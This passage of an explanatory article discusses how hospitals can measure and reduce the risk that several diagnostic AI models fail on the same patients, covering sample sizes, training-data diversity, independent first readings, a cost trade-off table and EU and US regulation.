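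Only patients with a disease count when measuring how often both models miss it. If 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs to test about 6,000 patients to include 300 who have it. Several films of the same patient don't count as several patients. If the models never fail together in 50 patients who have a chest drain but no collapsed lung, the true joint failure rate among such patients could still be about 6%. It therefore makes sense to include extra patients for whom the cue is misleading, as long as the hospital weights the results by how common those patients are.

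### Making the models fail on different patients

The same arithmetic applies to training data. If 1% of patients belong to an unusual group, a training set of 300 patients has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, every model trained on that set lacks information about the group, and buying more of these models doesn't help the hospital fill the gap.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, use this kind of example to prove a limit on what any training method can do with shared data. Suppose a group makes up a share p of patients, and a single accurate model needs about 1/p training cases. With t times as many cases, the chance that the data contain nobody from the group is roughly e⁻ᵗ. To bring it below γ, developers need

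t ≥ ln(1 / γ)

That means about three times the data for a 5% chance and 4.6 times for 1%. These are worst-case figures from a purely theoretical paper, but the paper explains why running more models can't make up for missing information.

Training each model on its own data makes it less likely that all of them will be wrong about the same patient. If a model trained on a random sample has probability q of being wrong about a particular patient, then k models trained on separate samples are all wrong with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.3 and three models, that is 2.7%, while three copies of one model would all be wrong 30% of the time.

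This calculation assumes that every sample comes from the same source, so it is a poor guide to shortcuts. Suppose a hospital divides its films among three companies, and its marker gives any model trained on them a 95% chance of being wrong about a healthy patient with the marker. There would still be an 86% chance (0.95³) that all three models are wrong about such a patient. To avoid this, at least one company needs films from a hospital where the marker doesn't accompany the disease.

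A cheaper option is to train several times on the same data with different random numbers. This helps if the error depends on those numbers, but not if it comes from the data. Cohen and colleagues give a guarantee for training methods whose answer about a patient rarely depends on which sample they receive. Let ρ be the largest probability that two samples lead to different answers when the random numbers stay the same. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples:

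probability that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and three models, the limit is 2.7%, compared with 0.1% for models trained on separate samples. Methods this stable also need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider separate samples more efficient unless there is another reason to want a stable method.

Buying products built on different base models may also reduce the risk, but the evidence is mixed. In Bommasani's experiments on photographs, the models with no shared base failed together most often.

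Independent first readings are easier to arrange. The doctor and each model record an answer before receiving any of the others. This can't prevent errors that the models already share, but it stops them from adding new ones by copying. In the invented test, the two models disagreed about 86 patients when they answered alone, and in each case one of them was right. When B was given A's answers, it copied the wrong one for 22 of those patients, which removed the disagreement that might have alerted a doctor.

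### When a different model is not worth having

A hospital that insists on models with different errors may have to accept a less accurate one. Suppose its present model is wrong for 5% of patients, and it can buy one of two others. Model B is also wrong for 5%, but 4% of patients are ones both it and the present model get wrong. Model C is wrong for 15%, and its errors are independent of the present model's.

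| Second model | Both wrong | Models disagree | Total errors if doctors settle 90% of disagreements correctly | Total errors if they settle 75% correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: accurate but similar | 4.0% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| C: less accurate but independent | 0.75% | 18.5% | 2.6% | 5.4% |

The totals are based on the assumption that doctors look only at patients the models disagree about. In that case, C is the better choice only if doctors settle at least about 80% of the disagreements correctly. With C, doctors also have more than nine times as many disagreements to settle, and may become less careful as a result.

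Diversity among models has no such benefit when each patient gets an answer from only one model, as when two hospitals treat separate patients. Dividing a fixed amount of training data has a similar drawback, since each model learns from fewer patients. Cohen and colleagues show that two models trained on separate halves of the data can fail together less often than one model trained on all of it fails. But the result assumes correct labels and a diagnostic rule the models can represent exactly, and medical data rarely meet either condition.

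### What regulators ask for

Müller and Berens note that the EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) oversight of medical software both emphasise robustness, fairness and transparency. A company can work on all three for its own product without knowing which other products a hospital uses.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires that if a device is intended for use with other devices, the whole combination must be safe. This would apply to a treatment program sold to work with a particular X-ray model, but less obviously to two detectors that a hospital buys separately. In the United States, most devices that need FDA clearance get it by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. That comparison doesn't test how the two products work together.

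Neither requirement specifically calls for counting the patients for whom two products are both wrong. More recent guidance on AI devices may go further, so a hospital should check what each product's approval covers before relying on one product to catch the other's mistakes.
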